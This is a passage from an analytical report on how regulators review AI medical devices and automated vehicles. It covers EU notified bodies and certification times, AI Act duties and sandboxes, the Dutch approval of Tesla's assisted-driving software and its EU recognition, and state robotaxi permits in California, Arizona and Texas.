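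Elsewhere the agency has been loosening its requirements. In February 2026 it proposed to end 510(k) submissions for a list of class II device types, as set out in PolicyRisk's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2026). In June it announced that it would stop enforcing the requirement for certain low-risk devices that it had never classified, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. Neither measure is specific to AI, but both show how much depends on one decision when a single agency handles review. An exemption removes the review for the whole country, and no second regulator can require it.

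## AI medical devices in the European Union: certification by any one of some fifty bodies

The maker of an AI medical device in the European Union chooses among notified bodies, any one of which can certify the device, rather than applying to a central agency like the FDA. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the European Commission, counted 52 notified bodies for medical devices in February 2026, plus one that handles only laboratory tests. The 52 work under the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced looser directives in May 2021.

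### From risk class to CE mark

A company that builds a program to mark possible tumours on chest X-rays starts by defining the program's intended purpose, which determines its risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, but it is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Because a missed tumour can kill, the company and its reviewer may well disagree about the class. A notified body must certify software in any of these three classes, but not in class I. Under the old directives, the makers of many diagnostic programs could put them in class I and certify them themselves.

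The company then looks for a body whose designation covers this type of device, asks for a quotation, applies and signs a contract. The body audits the company's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products), partly on the company's premises. It also reviews the technical file, which contains the risk analysis, the test results and a clinical evaluation. In the clinical evaluation, the company argues from trials or existing literature that the device performs as claimed.

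The body reviews the file of every class III device. For class IIa and most of class IIb, it reviews the files of only a representative sample, so a company with several similar X-ray tools may sell one whose file no outsider has read. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the company can put the CE mark on its product. The body then audits the company every year and must make at least one unannounced visit every five years.

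Each member state has an authority that designates and supervises the notified bodies on its territory. Since a body in one state can certify products for the whole Union, a lax authority is a problem for patients in every state. Experts from the Commission and other member states therefore join the national authority to assess each body before it is designated, and again every few years. The national authority also checks each body at least once a year.

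### How long certification takes

According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications under the regulation by the end of February 2026, and the notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The difference of nearly 15,000 does not measure how many applications are waiting, because at least 9,724 applications concerned changes to existing certificates, others were refused or withdrawn, and one application can lead to several certificates. The trend in the difference is more informative. It has fallen from about 18,100 in June 2025, although part of the fall comes from a few bodies that changed how they count.

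The surveys also cover the time from a signed contract to a new certificate. The table compares the bodies' answers from February 2026 with those of manufacturers, whom the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed separately about the period up to October 2025. A class IIa or IIb diagnostic program normally needs only the quality-system certificate, for which the body reviews sample files. A class III program also needs a product certificate.

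| Time from contract to certificate | Quality system: bodies | Quality system: manufacturers | Quality system and product: bodies | Quality system and product: manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 23% | 8% | 18% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 25% | 51% | 21% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 20% | 31% | 21% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 25% | 10% | 33% |

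Certification bodies and manufacturers disagree most about long waits. Only 6% of the bodies put the typical time for a quality-system certificate above 18 months, compared with about 44% of the manufacturers. The manufacturers' survey circulated through trade associations and social media, and 152 device makers replied. Some of the gap probably arises because companies that have waited a long time have more reason to respond. But the bodies' figures are also flawed, because they count each body equally, however many certificates it issues.

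A few notified bodies issue a large share of the certificates. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* covers the 41 members of Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. Two of them had issued more than 1,000 certificates under the device and laboratory-test regulations, six had issued between 300 and 1,000, and the other 33 had issued fewer than 300 each. The median was 68. For a new device certificate, 48% of members reported 13 to 18 months, and 14% reported less than six. These percentages count each body equally, so if the largest bodies are also the slowest, many manufacturers could wait longer than 18 months.

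Neither of these periods includes the time before the contract is signed. Among the manufacturers, 44% said that preparing an application took 6 to 12 months, and 42% then waited more than three months for a signed contract. The bodies' own records show a shorter wait, with about 65% of applications reaching a contract within two months. None of these surveys separates AI products from other devices, so they give a maker of diagnostic software only a rough estimate of well over a year for the whole process.

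### Where the time goes

In June 2025 the Austrian National Public Health Institute asked notified bodies how the time between contract and certificate was split between them and the manufacturers. On average, they attributed 44% to themselves and 56% to the manufacturers, who spend it revising documents. Individual estimates of the bodies' share ranged from 20% to 90%. Manufacturers see things differently, and 80% of them said they met the deadlines agreed with their notified body. Both accounts can be right if those deadlines are generous.

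Incomplete files explain a good part of the manufacturers' share. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 bodies said that no more than half of the submissions they received had all the required documents. In the survey of December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute also found that 48 of the 52 bodies had clients who asked to postpone sending their technical files, and 20 of those bodies said this happened with more than half of the files. These figures don't show whether files are incomplete because manufacturers were careless or because the rules are unclear.

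A shortage of reviewers is a less convincing explanation than it once was. When the new regulation took effect in 2021, the notified bodies lost their old authorisations and had to go through a long designation procedure, as the German industry association SPECTARIS complained in its *Survey on the EU Medical Devices Regulation*. Two years later, only 39 of the former 59 had completed it, according to SPECTARIS's *MDR Survey 2023*. The number has since risen to 52, of which 48 accept new clients.

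The bodies have even begun to shrink. Team-NB reported that in 2025 its members' own assessment staff fell by 8% and their outside contractors by 21%, the first decrease in more than ten years. Organisations with a year's work waiting don't usually let reviewers go, unless the work is waiting for someone else. (Accepting a client is not the same as starting on its file, though, and a body could have plenty of auditors for syringes and too few people who understand machine learning.)

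Much of the demand comes from the stricter law, which requires manufacturers to recertify devices that have been on the market for years and to have others certified for the first time. The manufacturers surveyed had 134,018 devices on the market under the old directives, and about 15% were due to move to a higher class and need a notified body for the first time. Of their 1,319 applications under the new regulation, 123 covered devices that were new to the system and 779 were for changes. A new AI product therefore competes for notified bodies' attention mostly with old products and updates.

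Dividing the work among some fifty bodies adds no extra stage, since the manufacturer needs only one of them, and it let capacity grow as states designated more. But manufacturers can apply to the wrong body, and practice varies between bodies. Of the reasons that bodies gave for refusing applications, 30% were that the device lay outside the body's designation, which cannot happen with a single national agency. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) also notes that bodies quote prices, set timelines and renew certificates in very different ways, often without a clear rationale. The division therefore makes the wait less predictable, but the stricter law and the unready files look like larger causes of its length.

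Refusals are rare (989 of some 32,000 applications), and the usual reasons concern the paperwork or the choice of body more than the safety of the device. However, nearly half of the manufacturers (73 of 152) had stopped supplying some device to the EU since 2021, and 46 of those 73 said one reason was that its sales did not justify the cost of having it approved again. Manufacturers reported a median total cost of €100,000 for a product certificate and a median notified body fee of €50,000. An industry survey by MedTech Europe (2025) also found that fewer companies choose Europe for a first launch than under the old directives. Its members want lighter rules, which is a reason for some caution, but the finding is consistent with the Commission's data.

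### The new time limits

From 25 February 2027, the European Commission will hold notified bodies to maximum times:

| Stage | Limit | Times the body may stop the clock |
|---|---|---|
| From complete application to signed contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Quality-system audit | 120 days | 4, plus 2 for each additional site |
| Review of the technical file | 90 days | 4 |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 1 |

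The audit and the file review normally run in parallel, so the longest path adds up to 170 days, of which 140 come after the contract. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions. The body and the manufacturer agree how long each stop lasts, and the regulation sets no maximum. Stops for an opinion from a medicines agency or an expert panel don't count towards the permitted number of stops. These limits are therefore similar to the "FDA days" in the American system, and a body can meet all of them while the manufacturer waits much longer.

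If certification takes 13 to 18 months and the certifying body holds the file for 44% of that time, the body uses roughly 175 to 240 days. Cutting this to 140 days, with the manufacturer's time unchanged, would shorten the total to between 12 and 15 months. That would be a modest improvement, and faster answers from manufacturers would save more.

The regulation has no penalty for lateness that directly helps the applicant. A body that runs out of time must continue until it reaches a decision, and it may not refuse the certificate because the time or the permitted pauses have run out. The limits do not apply to contracts signed before the starting date. The rules on changes may matter most to software makers. A body has 30 days to decide whether a planned change needs further assessment, up to 90 days for that assessment and 20 days to amend the certificate. A company that retrains its model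 every quarter could spend much of the year waiting, whereas an American change control plan would let it release each update without a new review.

Each body will also have to publish a yearly report on how long its assessments took and what they cost, so that manufacturers can compare. MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026) welcomes the package as a short-term measure. Publishing these figures should put pressure on slow and expensive bodies. But the reports will not show how carefully a body reads a file, so bodies competing on speed and price will have a reason to take less care.

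### Do manufacturers shop for lenient bodies?

Under the EU's old medical device directives, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and audited it repeatedly. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The Court of Justice of the EU later held that the old rules placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test devices.

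The PIP case is better evidence of shallow review than of companies shopping for a lenient certifier, though it is often cited as proof of shopping. PIP deceived its auditors by hiding the material before visits it knew about in advance, and a stricter body with the same duties might have missed it too.

The 2012 undercover investigation gives more direct evidence about shopping for a lenient reviewer. Journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and an all-metal hip implant, and gave the implant design problems like those of a real hip that its maker had already withdrawn. They then approached notified bodies in several countries. A Czech body reviewed the file and indicated that it was willing to certify the implant. The journalists were looking for weak reviewers, so the result can't be used to estimate how many there were, but a manufacturer needs certification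 from only one body.

In response, the Medical Device Regulation bars a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment. When applying, the manufacturer must disclose whether another body has refused the product and whether it has withdrawn an application elsewhere. If a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the body must tell the others, so withdrawing early does not hide a likely refusal. A manufacturer can still apply to several bodies in turn, but each will know about the earlier applications. The drawback that Farhi and colleagues found in compulsory disclosure matters less here, because the information goes to the next reviewer rather than to the hospital.

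The joint assessments, which began in 2013, before the new regulation, seem to have removed some weak bodies. Europe had around eighty notified bodies for devices at the time of the scandals and 59 shortly before the regulation took effect. The remaining bodies also became more willing to withdraw certificates. According to Team-NB, its members withdrew 244 certificates in 2010 (about 14 each), 915 in 2012 (33 each) and 1,881 in 2016 (90 each). Not all of the increase reflects stricter supervision, since a certificate can also be withdrawn because the client closed down, stopped making the product or moved to another body. But the timing is consistent with stricter supervision, and bankruptcies are unlikely to explain a sixfold rise per body.

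Evidence on whether manufacturers shop for lenient bodies is much thinner. Nobody publishes the two figures that would settle the matter: how many refused products later obtained a certificate from another body, and how recall rates compare between products certified by different bodies. The conditions for shopping certainly remain. Losing a single large client would noticeably reduce the business of a body with the median of 68 certificates. The European Commission found that at renewal some bodies looked at a few selected documents while others repeated something close to the original assessment. A manufacturer that knew which bodies did less could save a great deal of money, whether or not its product had problems. The new rules narrow this difference by limiting what a body may examine at renewal, so the more thorough bodies have to examine less.

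### What evidence stands behind the CE mark

Outsiders can see less of a European review than of an American one. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most diagnostic software has nothing comparable to the FDA's decision summaries. Researchers have had to look for published papers instead.

In 2021, Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products in radiology and found none for 64 of them. For 18, at least one study went beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, for example by examining whether the software changed doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the review with papers up to March 2023, when there were 173 products. The share with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond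 technical performance and diagnostic accuracy had risen from 18% to 31%.

The quantity of evidence increased more than its quality. Only 45% of the papers were independent of the company that sold the product, compared with 49% in the earlier review, and only 16% of the studies were prospective. The improvement can't be credited to the stricter regulation, because long transition periods allowed many products to stay on the market under the old directives, and companies may have published simply because hospitals started to ask for studies. Because the technical file is confidential, the lack of a published paper also doesn't prove that the notified body saw no data.

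### A second set of duties from the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include AI software that a notified body must review under device law. The maker of such software will have to show that the training data are suitable and sufficiently representative, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the date to 2 August 2028 for products covered by other EU safety laws, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

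The notified body that assesses a device is supposed to check the AI requirements in the same procedure, so on paper there is no second reviewer. The industry still complains of double assessment, because device law already requires risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, and similar requirements worded differently in two laws can produce two sets of documents. The complaint has some merit, but the AI Act has more detailed rules on training data than device law does, and those rules are meant to catch products such as a tumour detector that works poorly on women or on older scanners.

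Manufacturers' associations, including MedTech Europe, want lawmakers to move medical devices to another part of the AI Act, where the Act's requirements would apply only through each sector's own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, makes that move for machinery but leaves medical devices where they were. The European Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June.

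The question is still open because the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device law would move them after all. It would also end the five-year limit on certificates. The proposal was still pending in May 2026, when MedTech Europe called it the industry's ultimate priority. A company planning a launch for late 2028 therefore has to prepare for requirements that may no longer apply to it directly by then.

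Designation could make the double assessment a cause of real delay rather than just extra paperwork. A notified body may check the AI requirements only once its authority has confirmed that it has the necessary independence and expertise. A manufacturer whose body lacks this confirmation in August 2028 would have to bring in a second body or switch to another. Designation under the device regulation was also slow. At the end of 2020, a few months before the regulation took effect, 18 bodies were designated for devices under it, and the number passed 50 only in 2025, by Team-NB's count. The extra year gives authorities more time, but the recent staff cuts will not help the bodies build expertise in AI. If only ten or fifteen bodies are ready, many applicants will have little choice of reviewer, even though the law lets them choose.

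### National sandboxes

The AI Act also requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, alone or with others, where companies can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before release. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there. At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and learned, which notified bodies must take into account favourably to help speed up their own assessment.

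This means a company could also choose the country whose sandbox checks products least closely, get a positive report there and present it to a notified body in another country. That body would be relying partly on an authority that it did not choose and does not supervise. A small country might offer easy admission and light supervision to attract start-ups.

This pattern is predicted from the incentives in the law and has not yet been observed. Several things could keep the effect small. A sandbox report does not replace a certificate, the company remains liable for harm it causes during testing, and a maker of diagnostic software needs hospitals and patient data, which are hard to move to the country with the mildest regulator. A start-up may also prefer a demanding sandbox if a report from one carries more weight with the notified body it must convince next.

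## Automated driving in Europe: one national approval and its recognition elsewhere

A carmaker in the European Union can choose its reviewer, as a medical device maker can, but only from among public authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which a national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer applies to one authority, and an ordinary EU type approval from that authority is valid in all 27 member states. Much of the authorities' work must be routine, since the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components.

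In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The federal regulator checks compliance afterwards.

### The exception for new technology

Existing rules may exclude a new technology simply because their drafters didn't foresee it. Article 39 of the European Union regulation lets a manufacturer seek approval for such a technology anyway. The manufacturer still applies to one authority, but it must explain why its product can't meet particular rules and present test results proving that the product is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as those rules require.

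In such a case, the authority needs the European Commission's permission to open the whole market. The Commission decides after the member states vote in a committee. At least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. In the meantime, the authority may grant a provisional approval for its own territory and send the file to the other states. Each can accept that approval by notifying the authority in writing, without running its own tests.

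Under Article 39, each state first decides for its own territory and may rely on another state's approval. The process ends with something close to the committees that Sah and Stiglitz studied, since no single state can open the whole market or keep it closed on its own.

If the Commission refuses permission, the provisional approval ends six months later. In November 2025, however, RDW said that without a majority vote the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and other states could still adopt it. Both could be true if the vote failed but the Commission never formally refused permission, because only a refusal starts the six months. The Danish road authority expects a rejection to end every national approval based on the Dutch one, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

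If the Commission agrees, the approval lasts at least 36 months, and Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, expects this to take about two years. Any manufacturer could then use the technology, so the vote on one company's product also affects what its competitors may sell.

### Tesla's application to RDW

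Tesla asked RDW to approve software it then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

Existing rules already allow systems that steer while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and hands-free driving on motorways. According to Traficom, Tesla's system differs by letting drivers keep their hands off the wheel at different speeds and in almost all weather. It can also adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain. Tesla needed some further exemptions because the rules assume separate driving functions, whereas its software works as a single system. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, the international rule for driver assistance. But the European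 Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, says in its letter *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the functions appear to go beyond even the next planned amendments to that rule.

RDW and Tesla started a joint test programme about 18 months before the decision, around autumn 2024. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW. Testing took over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including on busy city streets and in extreme weather. RDW also used Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the software, and compared them with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis.

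RDW hasn't said who drove the test cars. If Tesla's own staff drove them, as they did in trials in Finland, this comparison would favour the software, because someone whose job is to watch for mistakes will probably catch more of them than a customer would.

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Sensors must monitor whether the driver is watching the road and can take the wheel at once, and the system locks out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. RDW also requires Tesla to submit its mandatory safety reports monthly instead of yearly. Tesla must check every software update with RDW in advance, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. That is stricter than an American change control plan for medical software, which lets the manufacturer release planned updates on its own.

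RDW's claims about safety became more modest. At first it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors drivers so strictly. After a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, it wrote "at least as safe as", which is closer to the legal test. By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the software had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW didn't define "relevant". Even if there were no incidents at all, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres (at 95% confidence). Fatal crashes are much rarer than that in ordinary driving, so the record can't yet show whether the software makes them more or less common.

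### Acceptance by other states and the EU vote

| Date | Event | Days since Dutch approval |
|---|---|---|
| Around autumn 2024 | RDW and Tesla begin joint testing | |
| 22 November 2025 | Tesla announces approval for February 2026; RDW corrects this | |
| 10 April 2026 | RDW grants provisional approval | 0 |
| 5 May 2026 | RDW presents its case to the EU committee | 25 |
| By 12 June 2026 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania have accepted | 63 at most |
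| 30 June 2026 | Committee discusses the system without a vote | 81 |
| 6 October 2026 | Committee discusses it again without a vote | 179 |
| 3 November 2026 | RDW announces that it has approved a lower speed margin | 207 |
| 19 November 2026 | Italy accepts, bringing the total to twelve states | 223 |
| 15 December 2026 | Committee meets, with a vote possible | 249 |

ETSC's letter *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026) lists the first four countries to accept the approval and urges other governments to ask for more evidence. Croatia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia had also accepted it by the time Italy did. The twelve states, including the Netherlands, have 28.6% of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026).

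Some governments hesitated for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of RDW's tests. Finland waited partly because only about 6,500 cars there could use the software, while the EU decision would affect every manufacturer. Greece announced a bill on 20 May to recognise the Dutch approval, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, but was not among the twelve in November.

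In June, Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the option to drive above the speed limit, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). Germany has not accepted the Dutch approval either, but its transport ministry wrote in October that it supported quick EU-wide approval. TechCentral.ie reports that France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag reports that the French government has not made its position public.

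If Germany and all twelve states that already allow the system voted for it, they would represent 47.1% of the population. Adding France would bring the total to 14 states and 62.4%, still short of both the number of states and the share of population required. Spain and Poland together could replace France. But a state that has accepted the Dutch approval at home doesn't have to vote for it in the committee, so even the first twelve votes are not certain.

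The committee had not voted by early December 2026. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated 1 December, lists the 15 December meeting as a possible date for the vote, and the draft agenda sets aside 30 minutes for the item. Matta (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission was still asking for changes on safety grounds.

### What the other states' reviews changed

The other states reviewed a file that Tesla and RDW had prepared, so they were likely to share some of RDW's mistakes. But several had some experience of their own. Finland had allowed Tesla's drivers to test there for years. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* describes emails in which a Danish official was impressed by how the car handled Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Finnish official asked colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads.

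Traficom raised this and other concerns publicly in June. A driver who takes over suddenly must first move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Finnish main roads also have bends and hills that block the view of a camera-based system, yet the software can overtake there. Tesla warns in its manual that the system doesn't work optimally on very curved roads. Traficom still viewed the software positively overall and thought it often made safer decisions than a human driver. Finland had accepted the approval by late November, but it isn't clear how far Tesla had resolved the agency's concerns by then.

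The second review had a clearer effect on how far the car could exceed the speed limit. RDW had approved a setting that let the driver choose a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, so a car in a 50 km/h zone could travel at 75 km/h. Tesla argued that drivers needed this flexibility when the software misread a limit or when keeping strictly to the limit would disrupt traffic. Traficom pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding. On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved a reduction to 10%, which allows 55 km/h in the same zone (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, after the German transport ministry had called the old one somewhat misleading.

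Formally, Tesla requested both changes, but Infobae, citing Electrek, reports that the German government secured them in return for its support. If so, Germany's influence came from its vote in the committee, and the need for a majority led to a change for the whole of Europe. Refusing to accept the Dutch approval would have kept the software off German roads but given Tesla less reason to change it elsewhere.

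RDW knew about the speed setting and judged it acceptable, but other governments disagreed. Their dispute was about priorities rather than errors, so Ting's argument for a second agency fits it better than the Sah–Stiglitz model does.

The most serious allegation about the evidence came from Reuters, which, according to ETSC, reported on 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW replied that it had checked Tesla's data and had not relied on them alone. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the underlying file, which Tesla asked to keep sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW says type-approval law limits what it may publish because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information.

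### Why Tesla might have chosen the Netherlands

Neither Tesla nor RDW has publicly explained why Tesla chose RDW. Expertise is a plausible reason, since RDW approves a great many vehicles and components and was prepared to run a long joint test programme. Another possible reason is that Tesla has long had its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

Tesla tried to influence the timing. In November 2025 it announced that RDW had committed to approval in February 2026, and it urged Tesla drivers to thank the authority. RDW replied that the two had agreed only that Tesla would demonstrate compliance by then, and asked people to stop contacting its customer service. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports on internal emails that show Tesla putting pressure on RDW during the review. RDW still did not decide until April. The decision followed more than 18 months of testing and monthly reports,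 so Tesla was probably not simply looking for the easiest reviewer.

On the other hand, RDW accepted the 50% speed margin and then argued that its decision should apply throughout Europe. "If it is good enough for the Netherlands, it is good enough for Europe," its head of type approvals told Reuters in April. A thorough reviewer can still be lenient on a point that matters to the applicant. No evidence has emerged that another authority turned Tesla down or asked for tests that RDW didn't require. Such evidence would make it much more likely that this was arbitrage.

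Article 39 also gives manufacturers less reason to seek out a lenient first authority than ordinary type approval does, since that authority can grant access only to its own country. But the first approval will make it harder for member states to vote no in December, because drivers in twelve countries can now use the software and an EU-level refusal would take away a function they pay for.

### The critics' case

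ETSC mainly objects to how much depends on one national approval and a committee that meets in private. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that the committee could open cities and country roads to hands-off driving within weeks. That did not happen within weeks. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC argues that Articles 39 and 40 together turn the committee's vote into a major policy decision, with no formal opportunity for outsiders to comment. This seems right, because a closed procedure may suit a new type of headlamp, but here it could change what every carmaker is allowed to offer.

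ETSC also disputes the safety benefit in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, which states that independent research has found no evidence that this kind of assistance improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. The letter also cites US federal investigations of the American version, including one into cars running red lights. RDW answers that the American and European versions are not comparable, partly because the European one monitors drivers more strictly. That answer weakens the investigations as evidence against the approval, but it also means Tesla cannot rely on its American record to support the approval.

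### How much time recognition added

Under ordinary type approval, all 27 states would have had to admit the software on 10 April 2026. Lithuania and Estonia accepted it within about six weeks, while Italy took 223 days. States that wait for the EU decision will have waited at least 249 days, even if the committee votes in favour on 15 December. That is a little under half as long as RDW's 18 months of testing.

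Part of this time went into changing the product, and the lower speed margin was ready only in November. The committee's calendar also contributed, because the meetings that dealt with Tesla were eight to fourteen weeks apart. Each question left open at one meeting could therefore add two or three months.

Recognition also let some drivers start using the software earlier than a single EU decision would have. Without Article 39's provisional stage, nobody in the EU could have used it before December. Instead, countries with a little over a quarter of the EU's population got it between April and November, most of them while drivers could still set it to exceed the speed limit by 50%.

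## Robotaxis in the United States: permits from separate states

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so a robotaxi company there doesn't have to convince an agency like RDW. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets the safety standards, while states license drivers and decide who may use their roads. This division works badly for self-driving cars because the system that replaces the driver is part of the vehicle.

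The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that NHTSA at the time had no standard for automated driving and no procedure for testing it. Developers could choose to send the agency a report on their safety measures, but the agency didn't evaluate these reports.

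Federal law bars states from setting their own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. No federal standard covers automated driving, so states are largely free to regulate it. In June 2019, 29 states had some policy on testing automated vehicles and 21 had none.

### The federal exemption

NHTSA does review a vehicle in advance if its design breaks an existing standard. Some standards assume a human driver, so a car without pedals or a steering wheel can't meet them. The manufacturer can then ask for a temporary exemption, usually by showing that its vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

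Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, avoids needing a federal exemption by keeping the driver's controls. Its new robotaxi, the Ojai, has a steering wheel and brake pedal that passengers don't need, according to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026). Amazon's Zoox built a vehicle without these controls. NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicles for demonstrations in August 2025, and Zoox began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas that September and in San Francisco in November. It needed a further exemption to charge for rides.

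### California's two gates

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits. The first allows testing with a safety driver. To get it, a company must already have tested the car under controlled conditions and trained its drivers. The company must report crashes and, once a year, how often the system or driver ended automated driving. The second permit allows testing with nobody in the car, under continuous remote monitoring. The third allows use by the public.

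The DMV tightened these rules in April 2026. Companies must now complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Mishra, 2026).

Companies must also deal with a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees taxi-like services. It runs separate programmes for cars with and without a driver, and a company needs its permission to charge fares. Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026) reports that Waymo secured seven approvals from the state between 2014 and August 2023, when it became able to charge for driverless rides, and logged more than 13 million test miles in that time.

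A recent application shows what the second review adds. In January 2026 Waymo asked the CPUC to let it serve a larger area and add the Ojai vehicle to its paid fleet. In May the CPUC asked how Waymo handled emergencies, because a blackout in San Francisco the previous December had left more than 60 of its cars stuck in traffic. It also asked how Waymo kept children from riding alone, which state law forbids. A union of ride-hailing drivers had complained about this, and the question was fair even though the union gains from any delay to robotaxis.

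The CPUC and Waymo had agreed to extend the review to 25 September, but Waymo announced the approval on 14 August, about seven months after it applied. The approval covers 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Waymo had been carrying passengers in its Ojai vehicle without charging them since June, so for that vehicle the CPUC's review delayed revenue more than it delayed exposure to risk.

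The two agencies still duplicate some work. Tesla, Waymo and Zoox objected when the CPUC proposed to publish more about where and when their cars can drive, because the DMV already handles that information. The CPUC went ahead in December 2026 but let its staff link to the DMV's postings. Although companies need approval from both agencies, the CPUC also decided to rely on the DMV to a modest extent when lifting suspensions. If the CPUC suspended a company only because the DMV did, reinstatement by the DMV can be enough to restore the CPUC permit, unless passenger safety is at issue (Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026)).

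### Arizona and Texas

Arizona took almost the opposite approach. The state's transport department (ADOT) advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that it required no special permits or licences. Under an executive order of March 2018, companies testing with nobody in the car had to declare that they met some basic conditions, including that the car could bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. The declaration was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and ADOT had no process for checking it. Companies with a person in the car didn't have to file anything. To charge passengers, a robotaxi company needs the same kind of permit as an ordinary ride-hailing firm.

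Texas also let companies operate without a special permit until 2026. Senate Bill 2807 now requires a state authorisation for anyone who carries passengers or goods commercially in automated vehicles. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but officials still had to write the rules, as *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, by the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), explains. TxDMV opened applications in April 2026, according to its *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), and enforcement began on 28 May.

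Texas's authorisation is closer to a filing than to California's approval. A company states that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop after a failure, and it gives emergency services a plan for dealing with them. It doesn't have to complete a fixed number of test miles. TxDMV has most of its power after launch, when it can restrict or suspend an authorisation. It also takes public complaints about serious safety concerns, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

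### Uber's move from California to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the cars didn't count as autonomous under California law because a person had to monitor them constantly. Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported that Uber refused the DMV's demand to apply for a permit.

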